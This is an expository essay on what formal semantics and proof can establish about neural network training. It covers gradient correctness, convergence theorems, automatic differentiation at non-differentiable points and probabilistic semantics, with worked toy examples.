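# What formal semantics of learning can and cannot say about what training produces

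## What a theorem about training can be a theorem about

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it means running a program that adjusts the weights until the function fits some examples. Formal semantics is the branch of computer science that assigns exact mathematical meanings to programs, so that people can prove what a program does as well as test it. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) date the first principled methods for proving programs correct to the late 1960s and describe how the avionics industry now uses descendants of those methods to rule out run-time errors in aircraft software.

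Training is also a program, so the same methods apply to it, within limits. A theorem about a training program can be about several different things, and only some of them concern the network it produces.

### The training loop as a program

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into training: an architecture (a formula with blanks for the weights), a dataset, an objective, and a learning rule together with a random way of choosing the first weights. None of this is hidden. A bare version of the program looks like this:

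```
w ← initial weights, drawn using the seed
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of the loss L at w
    w ← w − η·g
return the function x ↦ f(w, x)
```

The seed is a number from which the computer works out every random choice, such as the initial weights and the order in which it visits the examples. The loss L measures how badly the current weights fit the data. Its gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Software computes the gradient by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the code. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Practical optimizers have a more complicated update line, which George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) write in *TorchLean* as θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ), where θ stands for all the weights, Bₜ for the small batch of examples used in step t, and sₜ for whatever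 the optimizer stores from earlier steps.

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) treats a network as a map f: P × X → Y that takes a parameter and an input and returns an output. Fixing the parameter p gives a map f(p, –) from inputs to outputs. The learned function is f(p, –) when p is the final trained weights. Anyone who deploys a network cares about that function, and hardly ever about the weights themselves.

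A small case is a model with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has one training example, the input (1, 1) with correct output 2, and the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The gradient is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)·(1, 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount. With η = ½, one step brings the loss to zero. From (0, 0), the gradient is (−2, −2) and the step leads to (1, 1). From (3, 0), the gradient is (1, 1) and the step leads to (2.5, −0.5). Both pairs of weights sum to 2, so both fit the training example perfectly, but on the input (1, 0) the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5.

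With a smaller learning rate, training takes longer but approaches the same two places, because the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. *Direction Matters* (2020) recaps that in linear regression every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent cannot move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Here the only training input is (1, 1), so the weights keep whatever component they initially had along (1, −1), and the data provide no evidence about whether they should.

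### Denotational semantics and proof assistants

Denotational semantics is a rule that assigns each program a mathematical object, its denotation, built up from the denotations of its parts. In the example the update line denotes the function U(w) = w − η(w₁ + w₂ − 2)·(1, 1). The loop denotes U composed with itself T times. Here the composition simplifies. If the initial weights w₀ have the sum s₀, the loop denotes

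w₀ ↦ w₀ − ½(1 − (1 − 2η)^T)(s₀ − 2)·(1, 1).

For η between 0 and 1 the power (1 − 2η)^T dies away as T grows, and out come the two endpoints above.

So this training program has an exact, readable meaning. The loop that trains a large network also has an exact meaning, because if the data, the seed and the arithmetic are fixed, down to the order of every sum, the program returns one particular function. But nobody can simplify the composition of its many thousands of updates, so reading the definition tells us little that running the program would not. Simon and colleagues think that a theory tracking individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless". The algebra of training has a similar limitation. Cruttwell and colleagues build the model, the loss, the learning rate and optimizers such as Adam out of one kind of composable piece, which gives the whole loop a meaning.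 Working out where the loop ends up is a separate problem, and *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021), which covers the same line of research, found little work on convergence.

A second style of semantics, called operational, describes the steps that a machine takes. Abadi and Plotkin (2020), in *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language*, gave both kinds of semantics for a small language with conditionals, recursion and a built-in derivative, and proved that the two coincide. Such a theorem lets a mathematician draw conclusions about a program's run by reasoning about the function it denotes. Their theorem holds over the exact real numbers, which computers do not use. George and colleagues make the choice of number system explicit in TorchLean, their framework for writing and verifying neural networks. The same graph of operations denotes one function over the reals and another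 over 32-bit floating-point numbers, where results are rounded.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq (now Rocq), is a program that checks proofs. The user writes the proof in a formal language, with some help from the software on routine steps, and a small core of trusted code checks every inference. Urban and Miné give CompCert as an example of what this can achieve. It is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the compiled program is equivalent to its source, so long as the source has no undefined behaviour.

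No proof assistant can check that a theorem's hypotheses are reasonable, or that its definitions describe what people care about. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example. The version sent out for review assumed a bound on how far each neuron moves during training, and the final version proves that bound. Lean accepts both versions because each contains a valid proof of its own statement. A person has to read the hypotheses to see how much more the final version establishes.

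### Five subjects for a theorem

Mathematicians can prove at least five kinds of statement about the training loop. They differ in their quantifiers, which specify what a statement covers in every case, what must exist for it to be true, and what is only probable.

| Subject | Form of the statement | In the two-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient of one step | For every w, the computed gradient at w equals ∇L(w) | The code returns (w₁ + w₂ − 2)·(1, 1) |
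| The limit of the optimizer | For every start there is a limit, and the loss there is zero | w₁ + w₂ tends to 2 |
| One fixed set of final weights | For every input in some region, the output has a stated property | With weights (1, 1), inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0) in each coordinate give outputs from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| All weights the architecture allows | For every w and every input, the output has a stated property | Doubling the input doubles the output |
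| The distribution of final weights | With probability at least 1 − δ over seeds or datasets, a stated property holds | If the initial weights are independent standard normal draws, the prediction on (1, 0) falls between 0.5 and 1.5 with probability about 0.52 |

A gradient theorem covers every step of every run. George and colleagues prove in Lean that, for any input to a supported graph, the backward pass returns the true derivative, provided that each primitive operation comes with a correct derivative. This is a strong result, but correct gradients don't determine which function training produces. Both runs in the example used them throughout and ended on different functions.

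The order of the quantifiers matters in a theorem about convergence. Every start leads to a limit with zero loss, but the limit depends on the start. Someone could prove that every start has such a limit, and that the gradient is correct, and still not know whether the model predicts 1 or 2.5 on (1, 0), because a suitable start can produce any prediction there.

Zhu's theorem is a modern example of a theorem about training, and its full proof has been checked in Lean. It concerns two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the flow exists, is unique, and satisfies ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²e^(−λ₀t/2) at every time t up to any given horizon. Here r(t) is the vector of errors on the training inputs, y is the vector of correct outputs, and λ₀ is a positive number that depends on the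 training inputs and the distribution of the initial weights. The bound does not cover errors on any other input. Uniqueness does not extend it to other inputs, because it means only that each set of initial weights has one trajectory.

A stronger kind of convergence theorem identifies the limit. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, consider linear models with more weights than data points and show that, for a small enough step size, stochastic gradient descent converges to the zero-loss weights nearest the starting weights. In the example, starting weights with difference d = w₁ − w₂ lead to the weights (1 + d/2, 1 − d/2), so the learned function is x₁ + x₂ + (d/2)(x₁ − x₂). This is a theorem about the learned function at every input, but it covers only models that are linear in their weights. For nonlinear networks, Azizan and Hassibi offer arguments they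 call speculative.

A theorem about one fixed set of final weights covers the model's behavior across inputs, and training plays no part in it. George and colleagues take this approach with a linear classifier of handwritten digits. It classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly, and for 318 of the 360 a Lean checker confirms that no change of up to 0.02 in each input feature can alter the answer. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning verified finished networks and that training and data preparation were often neglected. The drawback is that each result covers only one set of weights. If the two-weight model is retrained from (3, 0), its outputs on the region in the table run from 2.2 to 2.8, and the proof for (1, 1) no longer applies.

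A theorem about all weights holds whatever weights training produces. For example, a causal mask stops each position in a language model from reading later words, whatever the model's weights are. But such a theorem also holds for an untrained network, so it can't be used to tell a good outcome of training from a bad one. A theorem about the reachable set is an intermediate case. This set contains all the weights that training could end on when the data may vary within stated limits. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and the label may be anything from 1.9 to 2.1. Each final weight is then half the label, so the prediction on (1, 0) lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

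When a theorem about a distribution takes the probability over seeds, it describes how much the outcome of training varies. In the example, with standard normal initial weights, the prediction on (1, 0) is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation about 0.71. When the probability is over datasets, the usual result is a generalization bound, which limits the average error on new data from the same distribution. Suppose that distribution only produces inputs with x₁ = x₂, and the correct output is their sum. Then both learned functions have an average error of zero and satisfy any such bound, but the distribution never produces (1, 0), so the bound doesn't cover that input.

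This also happens outside toy models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that changing the random seed could yield image classifiers that performed substantially differently on stress tests, even though they performed almost the same on the ordinary test. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, reported a starker case. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the seed. The word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training corpus, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The best seed on the held-out recordings was the worst on Common Voice.

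The mechanism there differs from the one in the example. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed acted mainly through the order of the data and through dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Most of the variation remained when dropout was switched off. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that varying the initial weights had effects similar to varying the data order. Neither changed accuracy on familiar data, but in the extreme case, changing one of them shifted accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90%.

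It is less clear how wide the distribution is for the largest models. Ginjala and colleagues found that a larger and more varied training set removed most of the seed's effect on how unequally the model served different groups of speakers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models' word predictions during training. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply. Those of the larger models later slowly converged again, but those of the smaller models never did. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures. Scale alone may therefore narrow the distribution, but outside simplified settings this is only an observed pattern, and nobody has proved a theorem about it.

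### Realistic networks and the answers on offer

Here, a realistic network is one of practical width and depth, trained with a standard optimizer in finite-precision arithmetic on real data. Simon and colleagues report that modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens (word fragments). Zhu's theorem, for 16 training inputs with 8 coordinates each, needs a layer of at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, thousands of times more than the number of weights in modern systems. It also assumes gradient flow instead of a standard optimizer, and exact real numbers instead of finite-precision arithmetic. Zhu openly acknowledges these limits. The two-weight model is not realistic in width, depth or data.

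Researchers have proposed five ways of getting from theorems like these to the function a realistic network learns. Simon and colleagues want to derive this function, or at least its coarse statistics, from the dynamics of training. Others would compute a region that contains all the weights training could reach. A third group checks the finished weights and ignores how training produced them. Statistical learning theorists settle for limits on average error that hold with high probability over the data. The last proposal is to replace proof with explanation, by estimating what a network does from its weights and structure without a guarantee that the estimate is right.

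## When the computed gradient of a program is the right one

Each update in a training loop depends on the loss only through its gradient. If the code returns a wrong gradient, a theorem about w ← w − η∇L(w) does not apply to the program that runs. This is a good reason to begin with the code for the loss and the function it denotes.

Calculus has rules for sums, products and compositions, but not for the if-statements, loops and functions that take other functions as arguments that model code also contains. Programmers can test a gradient by changing a weight slightly and watching the loss, but such a test covers only the points they try, while a theorem about a programming language covers every program written in it. Semantics also supplies a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the code, namely the function that the program denotes. Two programs can compute the same function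 and still get different gradients from automatic differentiation (AD), and nobody could call either gradient wrong without knowing what that function is.

### A language with a derivative built in

Abadi and Plotkin's small language has a built-in reverse-mode derivative. For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian J at a point is the m × n matrix of partial derivatives. Forward mode computes J·v, the rate at which the outputs change when the input moves in the direction v. Reverse mode computes Jᵀ·u, where u is a vector with one entry per output. A loss has a single output, so one reverse pass with u = 1 returns all n partial derivatives, whereas forward mode needs n passes. For a network with billions of weights, only reverse mode is practical.

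Their operational semantics follows the method of PyTorch and JAX, two widely used machine-learning libraries. To differentiate a program at some input, the machine runs the program on that input and records the arithmetic, leaving out the conditionals and function calls. It then applies the chain rule to this record, called the trace, and evaluates the result. For example, a programmer might write ReLU, a function common in neural networks, as "if x < 0 then 0 else x". At x = 3 the test fails, so the trace is x and the derivative is 1.

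In the denotational semantics, a program denotes a smooth function (one with derivatives of every order) whose domain is an open set. A set is open if each of its points has a small ball around it that lies inside the set. The function has no value outside its domain, because the program may run forever. Abadi and Plotkin prove that the machine returns a value exactly when the program's denotation exists, and that the value is that denotation. The theorem also covers programs that take derivatives of derivatives.

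Much of the proof depends on a trace agreeing with its program on an open set around the input, because two functions that agree at only one point can have different slopes there. ReLU meets this condition at 3, since its trace x agrees with it at every positive number. To ensure that all programs meet it, Abadi and Plotkin leave the comparison a < b undefined when a = b. A test that is true at one input is then true at all nearby inputs, so the machine takes the same branch for all of them. As a result, ReLU has no value at 0. They leave open how well this idealization fits practice, where programs do compare equal numbers.

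One of their examples is an entire training run, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
trained(x) = model(x, descend(w₀))
descend(w) = if loss(w) < maxLoss then w
             else descend(w − rate · gradient of loss at w)
```

Suppose the model is w·x, the one training example is the input 1 with output 2, and the loss is ½(w − 2)². Let the learning rate be ½ and maxLoss be 0.1. Starting from w₀ = 0, the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, where the loss is about 0.03 and descent stops. So `trained` denotes the function x ↦ 1.75x.

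This is the best argument for the semantic approach. The learned function is the denotation of a program, and the theorem guarantees that running the program computes it. AD can also differentiate through the training run. Each step halves the distance to 2, and training takes three steps from any starting weight between −1.5 and 0.2, so the final weight is 2 + (w₀ − 2)/8. The derivative of `trained(1)` with respect to the starting weight is therefore 1/8, and the theorem guarantees that AD returns that number.

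### Dual numbers and functions of functions

Functions in that language take and return only numbers and tuples of numbers. Programmers also write functions that take other functions as arguments, mostly to avoid repeating code. *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2020) gives the example of a network built with two such functions. One copies a single neuron into a layer, with separate weights for each copy, and the other chains two layers together.

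They prove the correctness of a forward-mode method that uses dual numbers. The method rewrites a program so that every real number x becomes a pair (x, x′), where x′ is the rate at which x changes with some chosen input. These are the rules for arithmetic:

```
constant c           becomes  (c, 0)
(x, x′) + (y, y′)    =        (x + y, x′ + y′)
(x, x′) · (y, y′)    =        (x·y, x·y′ + x′·y)
```

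Each additional primitive needs its own rule, which follows from the chain rule. The rewriting does not otherwise change the program's structure. To differentiate x·x + 3·x at 2, we start with the pair (2, 1), since x changes at rate 1 with respect to itself. The product x·x gives (4, 4), the product 3·x gives (6, 3), and their sum is (10, 7). The second number, 7, is the derivative of x² + 3x at 2.

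The function `twice` takes a function s and returns the function that applies s two times. The rewritten `twice` has the same text as the original, but its argument now works on pairs. If s squares its input, the rewritten s sends (x, x′) to (x², 2xx′). Applying it twice to (2, 1) gives (4, 4) and then (16, 32). The second component, 32, is the correct derivative of x⁴ at 2, although nobody wrote a differentiation rule for `twice`.

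An obvious way to prove that this always works is induction: if the parts of a program have correct derivatives, so does the whole. But one of the parts here is `twice`, and there is no standard notion of the derivative of a function like that. Huot and colleagues get around this with a logical relation, a definition of "correctly rewritten" that they build up type by type:

- For real numbers, take any smooth curve f from ℝ to ℝ. Its correct partner is the curve of pairs (f, f′).
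- For tuples, each component must have a correct partner.
- For functions, correct partners must send correct partners to correct partners.

The induction then works. For `twice`, if s and its rewritten form are correct partners, applying them to a curve and its partner gives another pair of partners, and so does applying them a second time. Calculus is needed only at the primitives, where the rule for products must match the derivative of a product. Finally, feeding the curve f(t) = t, whose partner is (t, 1), to a program from reals to reals gives the program's value together with its ordinary derivative.

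The proof also needs a space of functions for `twice` to act on, and ordinary Euclidean space can't provide one. Polynomials with d coefficients form a d-dimensional family for every d, and no space ℝᵖ with a fixed p can contain all of these families. Huot and colleagues instead use diffeological spaces. A diffeological space is a set with a collection of maps into it, called plots, that are smooth by definition. A function between two such spaces is smooth if composing it with any plot of the first gives a plot of the second. For functions between Euclidean spaces, this matches the usual meaning of smoothness, so a program from numbers to numbers has an ordinary derivative even if it uses functions like `twice` internally.

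They extend the result to lists and variants, which are values that carry one of several labels, such as "missing" or "present" for an entry in a dataset. Branching on a label is harmless because a small change in a number never changes a label.

Work on such languages continues, much of it on reverse mode. *Simply Typed Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation with Variants* (2026) gives a denotational proof of correctness for a reverse-mode method that handles variants. In the PhD thesis *Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation* (2026), the rewriting of the primitives alone determines how a whole program is rewritten. Correctness still requires the right derivative for each primitive and an argument that connects the rewritten program to differentiation.

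### Where branches break the derivative

Smooth languages of this kind have no tests on real numbers, such as x < 0, but model code contains many of them. The program "if x = 0 then 0 else x" always returns its input, so it denotes the identity function, whose derivative is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, automatic differentiation follows the first branch, differentiates the constant 0 and returns 0.

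The same thing happens without any visible if-statement. The machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow both return 0 for the derivative of ReLU at 0. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, but with this convention AD computes its derivative at x = 0 as 0 instead of 1.

The usual reply is that the inputs on which automatic differentiation (AD) gives the wrong gradient are too rare to matter. In *Automatic Differentiation in PCF*, Mazza and Pagani (2020) proved part of this for PCF, a small language that has recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments, and that can express any computation. They showed that AD is right except on a set of measure zero, which means that an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being in that set. If the primitives are constants, addition and multiplication, AD can fail only where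 one of a countable list of nonzero polynomials equals zero.

However, *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows with counterexamples that the rarity of non-differentiable points does not by itself justify the chain rule. Let f(x) = ½ for every x, and let g(y) = ReLU(y − ½) + ½. The function g is non-differentiable only at y = ½, but f maps every input to that point. The chain rule therefore requires g′(½), which doesn't exist, even though g(f(x)) is constant and has derivative 0.

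Filling in an arbitrary number wherever a derivative is missing doesn't work in general. It works in this example because f′ = 0, so the product is 0 whatever the number. Lee and colleagues construct two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, such that f′(x) = 0 but the composition has slope 2 at almost every point of a subset of the unit interval with total length ½. At those points the chain rule gives 0 instead of 2, whatever number we fill in for g′.

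That construction uses the Cantor function, a staircase with infinitely many steps, which is not something people put in neural networks. So Lee and colleagues look for a class of functions that leaves out such oddities and keeps nearly everything programmers use. An analytic function is one that equals its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials and the exponential function do. A function is piecewise analytic under analytic partition, or PAP, if two conditions hold:

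- Its domain splits into countably many pieces, each defined by finitely many inequalities between analytic functions.
- On each piece it agrees with an analytic function that is defined on an open set containing the piece.

An intensional derivative of a PAP function comes from splitting the function into pieces, each with its own analytic function, and differentiating the analytic function on each piece. The identity has more than one intensional derivative. If we treat it as a single piece, the derivative is 1 everywhere. If we instead use the constant function 0 at the point 0 and the function x everywhere else, the derivative is 0 at 0 and 1 elsewhere. This second split corresponds to the program with the if-statement, and its intensional derivative is what AD returns. ReLU can have any number c as its intensional derivative at 0, because c·x is analytic and equals ReLU on the piece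 that contains only 0.

These intensional derivatives exist and obey the chain rule at every input. To prove the chain rule, one combines each piece of f with each piece of g and applies the ordinary chain rule for analytic functions on every combined piece. Two intensional derivatives of the same function can differ only on a set of measure zero, because an analytic function on a connected open set is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that for programs built from PAP primitives and conditionals, both forward and reverse mode compute an intensional derivative at every input and the true derivative at almost every input. They credit Bolte and Pauwels with a closely related theorem based on a different generalized derivative.

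The theorem's only hypothesis about the software is that the derivative it supplies for each primitive is an intensional derivative. Lee and colleagues found that TensorFlow and PyTorch violated this for the square root, whose derivative they gave as infinity at 0. That single value made AD compute the derivative of √(x·0) as 0 times infinity, or "not a number", for every x, even though the function is always zero.

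A user can also ask for a separate proof about each derivative. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a tool that returns a derivative with a proof that it is correct and a domain on which it is valid. For the square root, that domain must exclude 0.

### A program that denotes x²/2 and diverges

Recursion makes the class of PAP functions look too small. A recursive program can halt everywhere between 0 and 1 except on a Cantor set, which is uncountable, and the function that marks the points of this set is not PAP. In *ωPAP Spaces*, Huot, Lew and colleagues (2023) solve the problem by requiring the inputs on which a program halts to form a countable union of analytic pieces, with no separate requirement on the inputs on which it runs forever.

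An ωPAP space resembles a diffeological space, with PAP functions in place of smooth ones and an order that handles recursion. The earlier proof that AD is correct changes in only one place. For real numbers, the partner of a curve f is now f together with *some* intensional derivative, instead of *the* derivative. The theorem covers recursion, functions of functions and discontinuous primitives, and the same spaces give meaning to programs that draw random numbers. The proof is for forward mode, and reverse mode is left to later work.

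It is tempting to think that measure zero now settles the matter for training: start from random weights, and the bad points never come up. Huot, Lew and colleagues disprove this with a short program. With step size 1 it reads:

```
g(x, n) = if x > 0 then (x − n)²/2
          else if x = 0 then x + n²/2
          else g(x + 1, n + 1)
P(x) = g(x, 0)
```

For positive x, the program returns x²/2 immediately. For negative x, it adds 1 repeatedly until the result is no longer negative, and n counts the additions. Starting from −0.5, it reaches 0.5 with n = 1 and returns (0.5 − 1)²/2 = 0.125, which is (−0.5)²/2. Starting from −2, it reaches 0 with n = 2 and returns 0 + 4/2 = 2, which is (−2)²/2. So P denotes x²/2, which is easy to minimize. Its true gradient is x, so a gradient descent step of size 1 goes from any point straight to the minimum at 0.

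Here is what happens with AD gradients from x = 3:

| x | Branches taken | Expression that AD differentiates | AD gradient | True gradient | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x > 0 | x²/2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | x = 0 | x + 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | negative once, then zero | (x + 1) + 1/2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| −2 | negative twice, then zero | (x + 2) + 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

From then on x falls by 1 at every step. The loss goes from 4.5 to its minimum of 0, then climbs through 0.5 and 2 without limit. Huot, Lew and colleagues ran the program in PyTorch, and it diverged there too.

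AD is wrong on this program only at zero and the negative integers, a set of measure zero. A random start almost never lands on one of them. But from any other start, the first step leads exactly to 0 and every later step leads to a negative integer, so AD is wrong at every point after the start.

Choosing the step size at random is not enough if the starting point is fixed. The program "if x = 3 then 9 else x²" computes x² for every input, but at x = 3 automatic differentiation differentiates the constant 9 and returns 0 instead of 6. Gradient descent that starts at 3 therefore stays there, whatever the step size.

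Huot, Lew and colleagues consider a differentiable PAP function f on ℝᵈ that is bounded below and L-smooth, meaning that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. If both the step size ε and the starting point x₀ are random, drawn jointly from a continuous distribution on (0, 2/L) × ℝᵈ, then with probability 1, gradient descent with AD gradients never increases f, and the true gradient tends to 0.

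The proof depends on whether a step can squash a large set of points onto a small one. A step sends x to x − ε∇f(x), so its Jacobian is I − εH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x. Where this matrix is invertible, the step is one-to-one nearby and can't squash anything. It fails to be invertible only if 1/ε is an eigenvalue of H, which rules out at most d step sizes at each x. So for almost every draw, the run never reaches a point where AD is wrong, and it coincides with the run that uses true gradients. In the diverging program, H = 1 everywhere and ε = 1, so 1/ε is an eigenvalue at every point and each true gradient step squashes the whole line onto 0. With ε = 0.9, the same program goes from 3 to 0.3 to 0.03 and converges.

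In practice people choose a step size such as 0.001 rather than drawing it at random. The theorem is still reassuring, because for any one loss, the step sizes that fail from more than a negligible set of starts have measure zero. The diverging program could be built only because its author knew the step size in advance. These probabilities are over the real numbers, however, and give no bound for the finite set of numbers a computer can store.

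### Lenses and the composition of gradients

Category theorists describe the backward pass with lenses. A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is a pair of maps, a forward map f: A → B and a backward map f♯: A × B′ → A′. Two lenses compose as follows:

(g, g♯) ∘ (f, f♯) = (g ∘ f, (a, c′) ↦ f♯(a, g♯(f(a), c′)))

The forward maps run in order, and the backward maps run in reverse order, each using the input its forward map received. For a smooth function, the backward map is the reverse derivative R[f](x, y) = J(x)ᵀ·y. The chain rule then means that the lens of a composite function is the composite of the functions' lenses. For example, apply f(x) = x² and then g(u) = 3u at x = 2. The forward maps produce 4 and then 12. Starting from 1, the backward map of g gives 3, and the backward map of f gives 2·2·3 = 12, which is the derivative of 3x² at 2.

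This account makes it easy to separate training methods that use a derivative from those that deliberately change it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) does so for methods that adapt a large trained network efficiently. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A, in W₀ + sBA. Its backward map, which takes a gradient G for the full matrix to (sGAᵀ, sBᵀG), is the reverse derivative of its forward map. GaLore trains the full matrix but compresses the gradient to PᵀG, so its backward map is not the reverse derivative of its forward map. A theorem about AD, however strong, would cover only the part of GaLore that computes G.

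A reverse derivative category is a more abstract setting in which every map has a reverse derivative that obeys axioms such as the chain rule. Differentiation can then apply to things other than real numbers. Atkey and Perera (2025), in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*, generalize differentiation in a similar way and machine-check their construction in the proof assistant Agda. With real scalars, the construction gives automatic differentiation. With true and false as the scalars, the Jacobian records which outputs may depend on which inputs.

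Spivak's *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) interprets a diagram of connected parts in two ways. The first stores only positions and gives gradient descent with backpropagation when the diagram is a function with parameters. The second also stores momentum and gives dynamics like those of mechanics. In both, the behavior of a large system follows from its parts and their wiring.

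### What a right gradient leaves open

The most useful part of the convergence result for theories of training may be a step in its proof. If the run with AD gradients almost surely coincides with the run with true gradients, then any theorem about exact gradient descent on such a loss also holds for the program, provided it computes with exact real numbers.

The condition on the loss is restrictive, though. A network with two layers of one weight each, trained to output 1 on the input 1, has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its gradient changes faster and faster as the weights grow, so no single L works for all weights. The loss of a ReLU network is generally not even differentiable. The theorem also assumes a constant step size and the full gradient, whereas most training uses small batches of data and varies the step size.

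Even when the condition holds, convergence does not determine the learned function. In the two-weight model, L = 2, so for step sizes between 0 and 1 the theorem implies that w₁ + w₂ almost surely tends to 2. The theorem does not determine w₁ − w₂, which affects the prediction for the input (1, 0).

Abadi and Plotkin's semantics determines a single function. That function was easy to find in the one-weight example because each step halves the distance to 2, but there is no such shortcut for large networks.

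## Training as a probabilistic program and the distribution of outcomes

A training program denotes a single function only after we fix the seed, and few people care about any particular seed. If we leave the seed open, training has many possible outcomes, and we can ask how probable each kind of learned function is.

A probabilistic program can draw random numbers and weight its runs. It denotes a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possible outputs so that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up. If the set of all possible outputs has size 1, the measure is a probability distribution.

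### Measures as the meanings of programs

Dexter Kozen gave one of the earliest semantics for probabilistic programs, using a simple language with loops and random numbers. Each program denotes a linear map from measures on the states before the run to measures on the states after it. A training step fits this pattern because it turns one distribution over weights into another, and T steps denote the composition of T such maps.

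Even a short program can have a denotation that is hard to work out. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, by Dahlqvist, Kozen and Silva, describes a program that follows a random walk on a two-dimensional grid until it returns to its starting point. The program halts with probability 1, but proving this requires a theorem from probability theory, and in three dimensions the walk may never return.

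Staton (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, describes the same idea more concretely. Let Ω be the set of all lists of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each random draw. Once we choose a list ω, the program runs deterministically and produces a result and a weight. It therefore denotes the measure

μ(U) = ∫ [result(ω) ∈ U] · weight(ω) dω,

where the bracket is 1 if the result lies in U and 0 otherwise.

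The weights come from observations. In one of Staton's examples, someone who has forgotten what day it is sees four buses in an hour. Buses come at an average of three an hour at weekends and ten on weekdays. The program draws "weekend" with probability 2/7 and weights the run by the probability of four buses at that day's rate, which is 0.168 for a weekend and 0.019 for a weekday. The total weights are 0.048 for a weekend and 0.014 for a weekday, so the probability of a weekend is about 0.78. (Staton's text has the two final figures swapped.) An ordinary training run has no such observations, because the data act through the gradient, so every run has weight 1 and the measure is a probability distribution.

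The distribution of outcomes should be the same whether a program draws the initial weights before or after the order of the data. Swapping two draws means swapping two integrals, which isn't valid for every measure. Staton's counterexample uses the counting measure, which gives size 1 to each real number. Suppose a program draws r uniformly from (0, 1), then draws s from the counting measure, and tests whether r = s. Exactly one s equals r, so "true" gets weight 1. If the program draws s first, a uniform r equals it with probability 0, so "true" gets weight 0.

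To exclude such cases, Staton uses s-finite measures, which are sums of countably many finite measures. The counting measure isn't s-finite, because a finite measure can give positive size to only countably many individual numbers. For program fragments with inputs, Staton uses s-finite kernels, which assign a measure to each input. An s-finite kernel is a countable sum of kernels, each with a total size that stays below one finite bound for every input. Huot, Lew and colleagues recount that Staton used these kernels to prove that independent draws in a probabilistic program can always be reordered.

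### Distributions over functions

Training returns a function, so its denotation should be a probability measure on a space of functions. Ordinary measure theory has no suitable space. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) cites Aumann's theorem that, whichever sets of functions from ℝ to ℝ we call measurable, the operation that takes a function f and a number r and returns f(r) is not measurable. A program could therefore apply a random function to a random number with no guarantee that the result had a distribution.

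Their solution resembles the diffeological spaces that Huot, Staton and Vákár used for differentiation. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from ℝ to X that count, by definition, as its random variables. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

- It contains every constant function.
- If it contains α, and f: ℝ → ℝ is measurable, it contains α ∘ f.
- If we cut ℝ into countably many measurable pieces and use a different member of the collection on each piece, the combined function is also a member.

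A probability measure on X consists of a random variable α and an ordinary distribution on ℝ. Sampling from it means drawing r from that distribution and returning α(r). A random function α counts as a random variable if its value α(r)(x) depends measurably on r and x together. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalizes the construction to sources of randomness other than ℝ and drops the third condition.

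Heunen and colleagues illustrate this with a program that draws a random slope and intercept, weights the run by how well the line fits five data points, and returns the line. The program denotes a distribution over functions, concentrated near 1.3x + 1.

Function spaces are more useful for comparing architectures than for studying a single one. Networks of different widths have their weights in different spaces, but their training programs denote measures on the same space of functions. For a single architecture, the final weights are a finite list of numbers, and a measure on such lists is enough to determine the probability of any ordinary statement about the network's predictions.

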